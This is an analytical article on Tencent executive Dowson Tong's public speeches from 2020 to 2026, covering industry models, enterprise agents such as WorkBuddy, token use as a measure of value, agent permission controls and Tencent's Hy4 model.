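# Dowson Tong's speeches at the World AI Conference and Chinese industry forums

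## Who is Dowson Tong, and what did he say at the World AI Conference?

Dowson Tong (汤道生, or Tang Daosheng in Mandarin) is a senior executive vice president of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging app WeChat, and chief executive of its Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG). He already led the group in 2020 and still led it on 5 June 2026, when he interviewed Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, on stage in Beijing. Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) includes a translation of the exchange.

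Outside China, people know Tencent mostly for chat and video games, but Tong's division sells cloud computing (rented computing power and storage), AI and software to organisations. According to *腾讯智慧出行* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a Peking University teaching case on Tencent's car business, Tencent created the division in 2018 to pursue the cloud business and the "industrial internet", meaning digital services for companies and public bodies. In its account of the 2023 customer summit, Tencent (2023) reported that the cloud business had 26 data-centre regions and more than 11,000 partner firms. So when Tong talks about AI, he is usually describing something a company might buy, often to an audience of potential customers.

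### Where he speaks

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), one of the two events that matter most for Tong's public record, is a yearly conference and trade fair in Shanghai that began in 2018. It has state backing. The Ministry of Science and Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai city government co-hosted the 2021 edition, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2021). Since then it has also become a diplomatic occasion. The organisers added global governance to the agenda in 2024, according to People's Daily's *一见·从上海，读懂人工智能时代之问的中国答案* (2026). Premier Li Qiang gave a keynote in 2025, when the event was also a high-level meeting on AI governance, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported. Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the ninth edition in July 2026, the subject of DigiChina's *Forum*. The trade fair remains large, with 1,100 exhibiting companies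 in 2026, according to CCTV News' *视频丨在这场大会，看到AI进化的中国速度* (2026).

The Tencent Global Digital Ecosystem Summit is Tencent's own event for business customers and partners. Tencent has held it every year since 2019, and the eighth edition, in October 2026, took AI and agents as its theme, according to Leiphone's *2026 腾讯全球数字生态大会* (2026). The 2023 summit in Shenzhen drew more than 4,000 people. Tencent sets the programme at the summit, whereas at WAIC Tong is one of many speakers (the 2021 edition had over 1,000), and officials and competitors also attend.

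### His record at WAIC

According to published sources, Tong appeared at WAIC in 2020 and 2023. Tencent also took part in other editions, but usually had someone else speak.

Little evidence survives of what Tong said in 2020, but it is fairly solid. The pandemic had pushed much of the conference online, and Tencent's chief operating officer, Ren Yuxin, spoke for the company at the opening on 9 July. Futu News (2020) published the transcript, which includes a greeting from Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, announcing that Tong and colleagues would have "more to share" at the company's own forum the next day. On 10 July, Tencent (2020) reported Tong's view that AI was the "CPU" of the industrial internet and a core technology of the "new infrastructure", a Chinese policy term for investment in digital networks and computing. He added that combining AI with 5G, blockchain and cloud computing would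 help it realise its potential. Tencent also published a full speech from the same forum, in which Jason Si, a vice president and dean of the Tencent Research Institute, presented the company's white paper on AI (Si, 2020).

Reports on the conference in other years feature other Tencent representatives. Ma spoke in 2019, as Qiu (2019) reported in *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome*, and Tencent Cloud's *2019 World AI Conference* (2019) does not list Tong among the key speakers at that year's Tencent forum. Ma was again the Tencent speaker in the Futu News (2021) report on the 2021 opening. For 2025, KrASIA's *Tencent ups its AI game with a flurry of releases at WAIC* (2025) quotes Wu Yunsheng, a vice president of Tencent Cloud, and Guo Chunchao, who runs 3D development for Tencent's Hunyuan models. For 2026, Economic Daily's *中国人工智能从“能说”到“会干* (2026) quotes Li Kan,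 the Tencent vice president in charge of its East China headquarters.

None of this proves that Tong stayed away. A newspaper that quotes one Tencent manager may not mention the others, so for 2019, 2021, 2025 and 2026 we know only that no record of a speech by him has turned up. There is even less evidence for 2018, 2022 and 2024, because no list of Tencent's speakers in those years was available to check. Searches for his name together with the conference lead only to 2020 and 2023, but a short panel appearance could easily have left no trace online.

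### The keynote of July 2023

Tencent did publish a version of the 2023 speech. Its timing helps explain its content. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a little over seven months earlier, and Chinese companies were racing to develop rivals. WAIC had a dedicated exhibition area for large language models for the first time, with around 30 on show, according to Global Times' *30 large-language models on display at 2023 WAIC* (2023).

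A large model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers count that data in tokens, small units of text (often a word or part of one), and they usually price the use of a model in tokens too. Tencent's general model, Hunyuan, had more than two trillion tokens of training data when it came out in September 2023, according to the company's launch announcement (Tencent, 2023). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. An industry model is a large model fine-tuned for one sector, such as finance or travel.

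The word "agent" matters more in Tong's later speeches. It means an AI system that plans and carries out a task with software tools instead of only answering questions. Describing the company's office agent, WorkBuddy, a staff member at Tencent's 2026 WAIC stand told CCTV News that people used to ask AI how to write a weekly report, and now the AI writes it.

The fullest source for the keynote is *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses* (Tong, 2023), the English text that Tencent posted on 13 July 2023. Tencent labels it an edited version that also includes "previous comments" by Tong, so it is good evidence of his position that summer but weaker evidence of what exactly he said on stage.

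Tong began with what Tencent had already sold. Its systems were at work in more than 130 industries, he said, as "digital smart employees" such as customer-service agents for financial firms and virtual news anchors. He then gave four conditions for a company that wants to benefit from large models:

- Start from specific business needs, and build the company's own model on top of an industry model.
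- Comply with regulations, and protect privacy and property rights in data.
- Make sure the training data are of high quality, with efficient tools for developing the model.
- Use a cloud vendor's tools, which save time and money in training, running and maintaining it.

He then discussed the limits of the new large models. General models learn from public literature and online information, which may contain errors and biases. They can solve "up to 80 percent of problems across various scenarios", but they often fail to meet a particular company's needs.

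Tong's solution is for a supplier such as Tencent to add a sector's professional knowledge to a large model, producing an industry model. The customer then fine-tunes the industry model on its own data to create what Tong called an exclusive model, which is specific to that company's work. He argued that an exclusive model answers more precisely and needs fewer resources, so it costs less and is easier to improve.

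Tong had made much the same case more bluntly a few weeks earlier. *Tencent throws hat into large model ring* (Cheng, 2023) reported him in June as saying that public training data contained errors, rumours and biases, and that this "noise" could expose a company to large legal liabilities or a public relations crisis. That explains why a success rate of 80 percent bothered him. A wrong answer matters little to someone chatting for fun, but it is a serious problem for a bank if its chatbot misstates the terms of a loan.

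Tong also addressed the risk that a customer's data could leak during training, since a company that fine-tunes a model has to feed it material that it would never publish. He offered three safeguards. Private deployment runs the model in an environment reserved for the customer, access control limits who can use the model and the data, and encryption makes the data unreadable to anyone without the key. These safeguards don't prevent wrong answers, for which Tong relied on better data and repeated testing after launch. He stressed that work on a model continues after deployment, and that companies need tools to manage data, test successive versions and keep improving the model.

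The examples came from Tencent's own customers. One was an unnamed "leading online travel company". Tencent built the company a customer-service robot on an industry model for culture and tourism, then refined the robot with the company's data. A user could ask it to plan a holiday and get back transport, hotels and direct booking links. Tong said this improved the service and brought in sales. The other example was Tencent Qidian, Tencent's software for managing customer relations. A fine-tuned model answered customers in more detail and in a more human manner, and sales staff could ask about their business data in ordinary language without first learning a complicated program. Tong gave no figures for either example, such as error rates before and after, sales or costs.

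He turned from business only near the end, when he said Tencent understood the challenges that AI raises "around human development, ethics and education". He did not say what the challenges were or what anyone should do about them. The next sentence of the published text begins "We believe, however" and returns to the goal of serving industries, people and society, and to the firms that would benefit from large models because they are close to users and data.

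### How well the argument holds

The 80 percent figure is the only number Tong's argument relies on. Wenhui Bao (2023), a Shanghai daily, quoted him on 7 July as saying that a general model can solve 70 to 80 percent of problems in 100 scenarios, but may not fully meet a company's needs in any given one. Tencent's English text gives only the 80 percent. Neither version includes a list of scenarios, a definition of a solved problem or the name of a model, and general models differed a great deal in mid-2023. The figure is probably best treated as a rule of thumb from someone who talks to many customers.

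A bigger problem is that Tong gave no matching figure for a fine-tuned industry model, and nothing else in the keynote helps a listener estimate one. If such a model solved 99 percent of a company's problems, his advice would obviously be right, but if it solved 83 percent, the company might do better to keep the general model and spend the money on staff to check its answers.

Tong gave this advice while his company, Tencent, had a related product to sell. On 19 June 2023, less than three weeks before the conference, Tencent launched a "model as a service" product, through which customers rent industry models and the tools to adapt them. TechNode (2023) reported that Tencent called it a "curated store", and quoted Tong as saying that most enterprises want "appropriate models at reasonable cost". *Tencent Launches AI Models Targeting Individual Industries* (Lv, 2023) reports that the store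 opened with more than 50 solutions for 10 industries. During WAIC, Tencent announced an upgrade that included a model for financial risk control, supposedly ten times as efficient as traditional methods (AASTOCKS, *Tencent Cloud's MaaS platform upgraded again*, 2023).

Tong's four conditions fit that product suspiciously well. A company that follows his advice needs an industry model to build on, a secure place to put its data, tools for training and a cloud vendor. Tencent sold all of these, and Tong moved straight from the advice to the product in his keynote. Tencent also had no general model to offer yet. Baidu and Alibaba had already unveiled theirs by June, as Cheng noted, while Tencent's Hunyuan was still in development, so Tong had good reason to tell customers that they needed something else.

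Demand was not overwhelming either. After the June launch, Lv had the impression that the service mainly helped existing clients upgrade old applications, with only a handful of new ones. Lv also thought both the technology and its uses would have to improve a good deal before many more clients signed up.

Tong was promoting a product, but the best part of his argument does not depend on the 80 percent figure. Companies hold data that no general model has seen. A travel firm's hotel contracts, refund rules and customer complaints from last year are mostly not on the public internet, so a model that learned only from public text cannot know them, however large it is. Tong made this point most clearly at Tencent's summit that September, when he said that businesses must add their own data so that a chatbot's answers "reflect accurate knowledge of their business offerings". By then Tencent had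 launched Hunyuan and had a general model to promote, yet he still said that a general model might not be enough. This makes him only slightly more credible, since Tencent was still selling the industry models too.

The data argument does not establish that a company has to fine-tune. Hotel prices change by the hour, and a model that finished its training in June does not contain a price set in July. For such facts, it makes more sense to connect a model to the company's database and let it look up the answer, which a general model can do without further training. Fine-tuning is better suited to things that last, such as the vocabulary of a trade, a house style or the steps of a claims procedure. Tong's travel robot, with its booking links, presumably needed both. He credited its accuracy to the industry model and the company's data together, so there is no way to tell how much the fine-tuning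 contributed.

His claim about cost has held up less well. Training a small specialised model may well be cheaper than training a giant one, but most customers would otherwise have rented a giant model, not trained their own. By July 2025, KrASIA was reporting that industry models had often seemed expensive and hard to put into practice, and that agents were emerging as a more flexible option. Wu Yunsheng argued there that the two complement each other, with the industry model holding the specialist knowledge and the agent using it to get a job done. Tong also talked much more about agents in his later speeches, though he did not drop his earlier theme. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that people tend to picture AI as one big super system when "there are many different types of models that serve different purposes", a remark Tencent published in *Unlocking AI for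 All and Bringing Value Within Reach* (2026).

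## How does he say AI should be developed and used?

At Tencent's September 2024 summit in Shenzhen, a little over a year after his Shanghai keynote, Tong told customers it was unrealistic to expect large models to bring huge changes to an ordinary company in the short term. He thought companies had started with very high hopes and were a little short of patience for long-term investment. He considered it more dependable to use AI in work they already did, cut costs there, and let the small gains add up. Huanqiu's *腾讯汤道生* (2024) has the full text.

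Tong spent much of the speech on weak consumer demand, price wars and companies selling at a loss to protect their market share. He said competition among Chinese model makers and the spread of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, had at least made models very cheap to use. By adding its own documents and industry data, he said, a company could already build a decent assistant for customer service or marketing. For the phone maker Honor, Tencent had loaded manuals and repair instructions into a "knowledge engine" and connected it to digital assistants in shops and online. Tong reported a marked improvement but gave no figure. He said LearnShare, Tencent's software for staff training and shared knowledge, saved Tencent itself more than 300 million yuan (about $42 million) a year.

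He was less positive about the competition when he spoke to journalists that week. Zhitong's *Tencent's Tang Daosheng* (2024) quoted him as saying that model makers were caught in "internal competition", a common translation of *neijuan*, where everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. He said the field had to "return to normal business logic". He also thought the public mood had swung from too much optimism about large models to too much pessimism. The competition had, however, lowered prices for his customers. According to Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, three big Chinese companies from other parts of the tech industry have since begun developing their own large language models.

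### Knowledge bases and agents in 2025

On 21 May 2025, at Tencent's summit on industrial uses of AI, Tong presented a plan with four parts. Zhang (2025), in *Tencent Focuses on LLMs, Agents, Infrastructure, and Knowledge Bases*, described them:

- **Models:** Hunyuan, including T1, which reasons at length before it answers, and the quicker Turbo S.
- **Agents:** tools on Tencent Cloud with which companies build agents that "understand the business, can execute tasks, deliver results".
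- **Knowledge bases:** searchable collections of documents, with LearnShare for companies and an app called ima for individuals and teams.
- **Infrastructure:** computing systems that run the models faster and at lower cost.

The knowledge bases are the biggest change from 2023, when Tong mainly proposed filling gaps in a general model's knowledge by training it further on the customer's data. When someone asks a question, software finds the relevant documents in the knowledge base and passes them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

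Tong gave the keynote at the larger customer summit on 16 September 2025. In its announcement, Tencent (2025) quoted him as saying "truly usable and practical AI applications drive industrial efficiency", before he turned to expansion abroad. The main product was version 3.0 of Tencent's Agent Development Platform. A customer could use it to build a model with retrieval, a workflow with steps the company fixes in advance, or a group of agents that share a job, all of which could draw on the company's own data. Tong also called AI Tencent's "new business gene", according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent's Tang Daosheng* (2025). He said Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, now received as many questions in a day as it had in a month at the start of the year.

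Tencent published some performance figures this time. It said its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, cut coding time by 40 percent and raised research and development efficiency by 16 percent. The gap is believable, since programmers do a lot besides typing code, but Tencent did not explain how it measured either figure. It also said LearnShare's answers were 92 percent accurate, so about one in twelve is wrong. That may be fine for looking up the holiday policy, but it is probably not good enough for the bank's loan chatbot.

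### Davos, and the conversation with Yao

At Davos in January 2026, Tong argued that different jobs need different models, so customers should do the choosing. "Customers want choices," he said, in the article that Tencent published afterwards. He also made cost a condition of success: "If the cost of using AI is too high, it simply won't scale." The article's grander lines, such as the one that leadership won't belong to organisations "chasing benchmarks or scale alone", are Tencent's own prose, not quotations from Tong. (Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare models.)

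Tong's conversation with Yao Shunyu on 5 June 2026 should be read with similar care, because the two men agreed about nearly everything. Banyuetan published the Chinese transcript in *万字长文讲清AI最新趋势及如何真正落地* (2026), which gives the length of the conversation as about 45 minutes. Sinica's English version is a machine translation, so its exact wording is only moderately reliable.

Most of the theory came from Yao. He said that AI had entered a "second half", in which the methods are mature and the hard part is finding good problems to solve. He complained that Chinese developers like to game leaderboards. He also said that a company's advantage often depends mainly on context, meaning what it knows about the user and the task. Yao also called AI a "long-term game", a phrase Deng (2026) quoted in the title of *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*.

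Tong said older software was like a "pre-prepared dish" because developers decided on the features and users chose from them. Developers of an AI product don't know what people will ask for, so they have to give the model tools and relevant information and let it work out what users want. He had noticed that as models improve, an agent needs less scaffolding (the code around a model that guides it through a task), and several of his teams had simplified theirs.

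He also said that if the product team likes a certain kind of answer but it scores poorly on the tests used in training, the model gets conflicting signals and the product behaves unpredictably. Model builders and product teams therefore have to agree early on what a good answer is. This is more specific than anything he said about developing models in his 2023 keynote.

### The case for agents in 2026

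In August 2026 Tong published a signed essay in Tencent's internal magazine, *Zhidian* (知点), about two years of working on AI. Yangtse Evening Post's *腾讯汤道生谈AI长跑* (2026) reported it at length. Tong spent much of the essay answering critics, but he also divided agents into personal agents, which work for the user, and service agents, which work for the organisation providing the service. That organisation is accountable for what its agent provides.

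Tong thought companies would need both personal agents and service agents. For example, when an employee needs a report on a customer, WorkBuddy, the personal agent, breaks the job into steps and writes a draft. When it needs the customer's records or the pricing rules, it requests them from a service agent, which checks the employee's identity and returns what that employee is allowed to see.

He built on this in his keynote at the Tencent summit on 29 October 2026, saying that the biggest obstacle to using agents in companies was too many "break points" rather than weak models. Caijing's *腾讯汤道生：WorkBuddy 将开放架构，支持企业自建 Agent 网络* (2026) describes his solution as connecting people, tools, systems and data. An agent that writes excellent sales reports isn't much use if it can't open the sales records. So Tencent tied WorkBuddy to WeCom, its workplace messaging app, and let it connect to other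 business software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside tools and data.

Tong expected office teams to discuss what they need, hand the task to AI, check the result and store it for later use, instead of passing files around. Customers would still choose the model, the agents and even the messaging app.

By this time he was no longer telling companies to expect little in the short term. Eastmoney's *腾讯汤道生：AI智能体重塑企业生产力 日均Token调用量已超500万亿* (2026) reported him saying that agents had become a necessity for employees, and that companies that did not use AI to decide and act faster would fall behind. The change of tone is defensible, since the models of September 2024 could not work on programming tasks for long stretches. In the August essay he noted that by late 2025 models could do so, and that the share of Tencent's code written by AI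 had jumped.

As evidence, he said China's daily token use had grown 5,000-fold, from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 500 trillion in July 2026, citing government statistics. He also said the enterprise version of WorkBuddy had reached half of China's 500 largest companies and 60 percent of the top 100.

The second set is hard to interpret because Tong did not specify what counts as a company using WorkBuddy. All its staff might use it daily, or one department might be trying it out. The launch date is also uncertain. According to Caijing, the enterprise version has been spreading since March, but the columnist Gao Heng (2026), in *生死存亡时刻，老钱腾讯也“慌”了*, dates its launch to June.

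### Tokens as a measure of value

Tong explained his reasons for measuring value in tokens to journalists during the summit, in Caijing's *对话腾讯汤道生* (2026). He said that people cared about model size and test scores in the first half of the AI race, but now care about what they get out of AI. Long, complicated office tasks use a lot of tokens, and tokens cost money, so token use roughly indicates how much a user is willing to pay to have a task done. He admitted that the measure was not rigorous.

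Token purchases have one advantage over benchmarks as a measure, because a company that buys more tokens every month presumably thinks it is getting something for them. A model can score well on a test even if nobody keeps using it.

Tokens measure effort, including wasted effort. Tong had raised this problem himself in June, when he told Yao that customers and colleagues were suffering from "token anxiety" and that he had seen models try one path after another, including some that might have been recognizable as dead ends. If two agents write the same report, one with 200,000 tokens and the other with a million because it took four wrong turns, the second has delivered five times the value by Tong's measure. Yao replied that a better model often works out cheaper because it gets the job done right sooner, which means that real progress can reduce token use per task.

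WorkBuddy's figures also show that token use is only loosely linked to payment. Its users were consuming more than 100 trillion tokens a day in early November, according to Gao, and its annualized revenue was more than $500 million. Both figures are minimums, but they suggest that Tencent earns roughly 1.4 cents per million tokens. Many of those tokens are probably cheap, because an agent rereads the same text at every step, and others may come from free use, so we can't tell from a rise in the total whether paying customers are behind it.

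Some of the 5,000-fold rise in the national figure also reflects a change in the kind of software people use, since an agent can easily use hundreds of times as many tokens as a chatbot answering a question. The rise is good evidence that AI use in China has grown enormously, but weak evidence of how much anyone has gained from it.

Tong offered a better test in Jiemian's *对话腾讯汤道生* (2026), another interview from the summit. He asked whether users would be willing to give the product up, and whether the savings and new revenue cover what a company spends on tokens. He believed that office AI already passed. He mentioned marketing teams that sold more on the same budget, and faster decisions, though he conceded that the value of these was hard to measure. He also said that a company that buys AI without reorganising its work may get no return. That sounds right, but it also makes it easy for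 a supplier to blame the customer when the product disappoints. Tong named no company whose accounts would show whether AI had covered its cost.

### What changed after 2023

Tong has fairly consistently preferred usefulness to test scores since 2023, although Tencent was still advertising at the May 2025 summit that T1 beat GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek R1 on several benchmarks. His view of where customers' data should go has changed. In 2023 he wanted it put into the model through fine-tuning. By 2026 he wanted customers to keep most of it in their own systems and have an agent fetch what it needed for each task.

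This makes it much easier to keep his promise to let customers choose their models. A company that has fine-tuned one model has to repeat the work to use another, whereas an agent that looks things up can switch far more easily. Tong told Jiemian that many customers do not want to commit to one model, that the rankings change every couple of weeks, and that prices vary by task. In the August essay he added that many of Tencent's own products use several models and send each type of task to the one that offers the best value.

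But a customer can get stuck with a workbench as well as with a model. A journalist asked Tong whether a company that left WorkBuddy could take along its agents and skills, which are written instructions for tasks. Tong said the skills could go, since they are just text, but that as the supplier he naturally hoped the product would be sticky. He didn't address the rest of what a company builds up there, including the context and results its agents accumulate. Tencent had just launched an online drive to store these, and moving them could be much harder than copying text files.

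Openness also suits Tencent because its own model is not the best. Lianhe Zaobao's *腾讯推出跨应用AI办公平台* (2026) noted that Hunyuan trailed models from DeepSeek and Zhipu in token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. If WorkBuddy ran only on Hunyuan, some customers would surely choose a competitor's product.

### Was Tencent late?

Some of the criticism of Tencent comes from its own chairman, Pony Ma. According to Gao, Ma told employees in January 2026 that the company had been slow, and that Yuanbao and Hunyuan had moved to Tong's division only at the end of 2024. In May he told shareholders that a year earlier Tencent had thought it was aboard the ship, but then found that the ship was leaking.

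Tong conceded some of this. On stage with Yao, he said that a company with so many products would be faster in some areas and slower in others. Sanyan's *腾讯汤道生复盘AI历程* (2026) reports that the August essay came out on the evening of the 25th. In it, he wrote that it would be impossible to feel no anxiety. Problems with computing power, among other things, had held back Tencent's models and products. But he saw the contest as a marathon in which the runners had "perhaps only just finished the first kilometre", and thought that steady long-term investment mattered more than who took the first step.

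His main evidence was the history of mobile devices. Nintendo had the Game Boy in the late 1980s and Apple had the Newton, a failed handheld computer, in the early 1990s, but the iPhone and Android won years later. Nokia, Motorola and BlackBerry all started early and dropped out. These examples show that a company can succeed after a late start, but not that Tencent resembles Apple. Microsoft was also late to modern smartphones, and Windows Phone failed despite the company's ample money and years of effort.

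WorkBuddy looks like stronger evidence. The research firm QuestMobile counted 32.35 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing. In early November, WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, compared with just over eight million for ByteDance's Doubao Work, according to Yicai's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). Its annualised revenue was twice that of Tencent Meeting, a seven-year-old product.

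However, Lianhe Zaobao reported that Tencent released WorkBuddy before ByteDance and Alibaba had rival products, so its success can't show that latecomers catch up. If anything, it suggests that starting early helps. Tong admitted in his essay that WorkBuddy didn't come from a long-term plan. The team grew out of a loss-making business in tools for programmers, which his division nearly cut back to save money. "Fortunately," he wrote, the division did not kill the project. Money has helped since then. TechNode's *Tencent reportedly makes WorkBuddy a top strategic AI priority* (2026) described growing spending on advertising and computing.

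Chatbots are the fairer test because Tencent did start behind with them. Yuanbao had about 37 million monthly users in September 2026, while ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million, Alibaba's Qwen 158 million and DeepSeek 123 million, according to the QuestMobile figures that Gao cites. Tencent had tried to close the gap by giving away a billion yuan in cash at the Lunar New Year. Yuanbao's daily users peaked at over 40 million but had fallen below eight million by 23 February.

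Tong still wrote in August that Yuanbao had a good chance of overtaking its rivals if it gave more accurate and up-to-date answers. In November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, acknowledged that Yuanbao had fallen short of expectations and that the company had sharply cut its spending on it. Tong had warned in October, speaking about experimental projects in general, that if users leave once the subsidies stop, a company hasn't found anything they value.

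The underlying models are also still catching up. Tencent released Hy4 in November, and its developers said it had significant room for improvement, as Yicai's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reported. Catching up is expensive. By Gao's account, Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, and would have been 83.3 billion without its new AI products. Those products therefore cost about 15 billion yuan in three months, while WorkBuddy's revenue was running at roughly 3.5 billion a year. Tong told reporters on 28 October that a mature business model would take a long time.

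He may still be right about the marathon, but the results so far don't support the idea that an early start matters little. He doesn't seem to apply that idea to his customers. In October he told them that speed was itself a competitive strength and that people who start using AI early understand it better. His colleagues were blunter at a management meeting that Tencent made public in November. They spoke of "corporate survival" and warned that companies that don't invest now may not get a chance to join the race later, according to Yicai's *Companies Must Embrace AI or Risk Being Left Behind, Tencent Execs Say* (2026).

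## What has he said about safety, governance and international cooperation?

When Tong talks about safety, he nearly always means how a company that uses AI protects its data and software and controls what its agents may do. He has said much less about AI's effects on society. Searches found no statement by him on what the law should require of AI developers, or on the danger that advanced models could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. He may well have discussed these subjects somewhere, because searches were limited for two possible venues, Davos and the World Internet Conference, a yearly state-backed meeting in Wuzhen.

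### Company data and the control of agents

In his 2023 keynote, Tong offered private deployment, access control and encryption to prevent leaks. Agents make the problem harder because they can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a bad answer. An agent with the wrong permissions can delete customer records or email salary details to all staff.

At the October 2026 summit, Tencent presented a "trustworthy AI" governance system. "Governance" here means a company's rules for its own software. According to Caijing, the system gives each agent an identity in the company's permission system, much like an employee's. It also logs what the agent does, encrypts private data throughout and blocks high-risk operations. Caijing's report ends with an unattributed quotation to the effect that safety does not give way to efficiency. The quotation is probably Tong's, since the article is about his keynote.

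This line is easy to agree with until the two conflict. Few people would object if the system stopped an agent from wiping a database. But people use agents so that they don't have to watch them, and every extra approval reduces that benefit. Caijing doesn't list the operations that Tencent blocks or report how often Tencent blocks harmless ones.

Tong told Jiemian why requests for sensitive data should go through other agents, as in his August essay, instead of WorkBuddy querying a database directly. He said the database doesn't contain all the business rules about who may see what. He treated WeChat as a separate case because personal chats are extremely sensitive. He also said that WeChat, with over a billion users, could not afford to run on a model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Privacy and cost both favored the same choice for WeChat, so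 the example doesn't show which would take priority if they conflicted.

Elsewhere in the interview, Tong discussed Muse, Meta's personal agent, which looks through a user's messages and notifications and works out unprompted what the user might need. He said WorkBuddy could do something similar if connected to a mailbox, and that the quality of such a product depends largely on getting enough context. He treated that context, in this case people's private mail, as something every competitor needs, and didn't discuss the risks to users of sharing it.

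He also said that companies no longer agonise over whether to invest in AI. More often, they tell him they want to use it and need to know how to build a secure environment for it. He told Caijing that meeting business customers' needs for security, observability and management brought in some revenue, but he played down the amount and said the main purpose was to help the product develop.

Observability means being able to see what a piece of software did, step by step. Wang Huixing, Tencent Cloud's chief technology officer, spoke after Tong at the summit, and IT168's *腾讯王慧星* (2026) describes in more detail what customers get. WorkBuddy's "observability centre" lets a company trace an agent's work and see where its tokens went, which uses produced value and which steps were slow or expensive. The finance department may therefore want it as much as the security team does. That is probably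 good for security, since companies tend to maintain records they use every day, but it makes demand for observability a poor measure of how worried customers are.

### AI-written code

Tong has been most candid on this subject when discussing Tencent's own programmers. When journalists asked which industries AI would disrupt, he said that Tencent had never liked the word "disrupt", but that the change was most visible in programming. He said that AI-written code is not necessarily easy to manage without enough constraints. Testing and quality teams were under enormous pressure, he said, because AI multiplies the amount of code that people have to fit together and keep free of bugs and security holes.

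Suppose, for example, that a team used to write 1,000 lines of code a day, ten of them faulty, and now writes 4,000 with the same error rate. Its testers face 40 faults a day instead of ten, and each new piece of code could conflict with more other code. AI can help with the testing too, but then the company needs some way to check the AI's tests.

He gave Jiemian an example from WorkBuddy, whose small teams work in parallel. One team might handle the left side of the screen, another the right side and a third the input box at the bottom. They can interfere with each other's work, and merging the versions takes a lot of effort. He said nobody yet had a clear "recipe" for organising this kind of development.

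According to Jiemian, WorkBuddy went through 100 major versions in seven months, or about one every two days. That pace is impressive but slightly worrying for a product that reads a company's records and acts on them. Tong gave no figures for bugs or security incidents, so we can't tell whether testing is keeping up.

### Effects on society

Little is on record from Tong about safety, governance or international cooperation. He ended his 2023 keynote by mentioning ethics and education but named no particular problem. That November, he called "Technology for Good" Tencent's key value, and the only measurable commitments he attached to it were carbon neutrality and 100 percent green electricity by 2030.

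In October 2026, Tong told Caijing that avoiding AI doesn't relieve the anxiety many people feel about it, and that those who refuse to learn will only feel worse. He thinks people really fear that others are using AI better than they are. This is sensible advice for an office worker who is afraid of falling behind, but it doesn't help a programmer who already uses AI all day and wonders whether the company will need as many programmers next year. No remarks by Tong about job losses or children's use of chatbots have turned up, although his division's chatbot, Yuanbao, serves the general public.

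### Rules for AI and severe risks

In 2023 Tong advised companies to comply with regulation, which is the closest he comes to discussing it. He does not say what the rules should be, for instance whether developers should have to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

His colleague Yao Shunyu has been much more direct about such abilities. At a science symposium, Yao warned that AI would soon be capable enough in biology to speed up drug development and to raise the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics. He urged all Chinese companies and open-source developers to take this seriously. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026), published on 9 November, reports his remarks second-hand, so the substance is more reliable than the exact words.

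Tencent had released Hy4 a few days earlier. Tencent (2026) promised to publish the model's weights (the numbers in a trained model) and system cards (safety evaluations) "in the coming days". Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company had limited the cybersecurity data used in training to make misuse harder. BigGo Finance reported that Tencent said it had kept the model's defensive skills and removed its hacking skills. Tencent also judged Hy4 to be far below the high-risk threshold in biology, because the model could not turn basic knowledge into a usable laboratory procedure.

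The controls that Tong presented in October can't do much about this kind of risk, because they depend on a company running the agent inside its own systems, with its own permissions and logs. Anyone who downloads Hy4's weights can run the model without these controls, and can also train it further on the material that Tencent left out. Safety then depends on what the model can do, which is why the system card matters. "Far below" is Tencent's own assessment, and outsiders can't yet examine the tests behind it. Yao argued that open models can also strengthen defences. That seems plausible for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix holes, but less so for biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software patch.

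Tencent also said in the release that Hy4 was entering the next stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps to develop better AI. The company presented this as research progress, but many safety researchers see it as a serious danger because new models could arrive faster than people can check them.

When Tong announced on 29 October that Hy4 was on its way, he had a natural occasion to discuss biological and cyber misuse. Press reports of his keynote mention the announcement and the controls for agents, but no comments from him on such misuse. Tencent as a company has gone further, helping Huawei, Alibaba and others draft a report on the safety of the most advanced AI for the World Internet Conference. The report warned that better pathogen design could create major public health risks. Tong's name has not turned up in connection with it.

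### Cooperation between companies, and between states

Tong gave his main speech on international cooperation at the German-Chinese economic summit in Shanghai in November 2023. Tencent published an excerpt as *A Digital Bridge for International Cooperation* (Tong, 2023). The "bridge" refers to business partnerships. He named BMW, Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Software AG, and said that Tencent could help German companies develop their business in China. Tencent was working with BMW on in-car software, including a version of WeChat, and on navigation maps and cloud services for self-driving cars.

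"There is no boundary in the digital space," he said near the end. This is wrong, because both China and the European Union restrict where companies may send personal data. A German carmaker would know this, since modern cars collect a great deal of such data. These rules are a reason to hire a partner with data centres in both places. But he didn't discuss how governments might bring their rules closer together, and the excerpt doesn't mention rules for AI.

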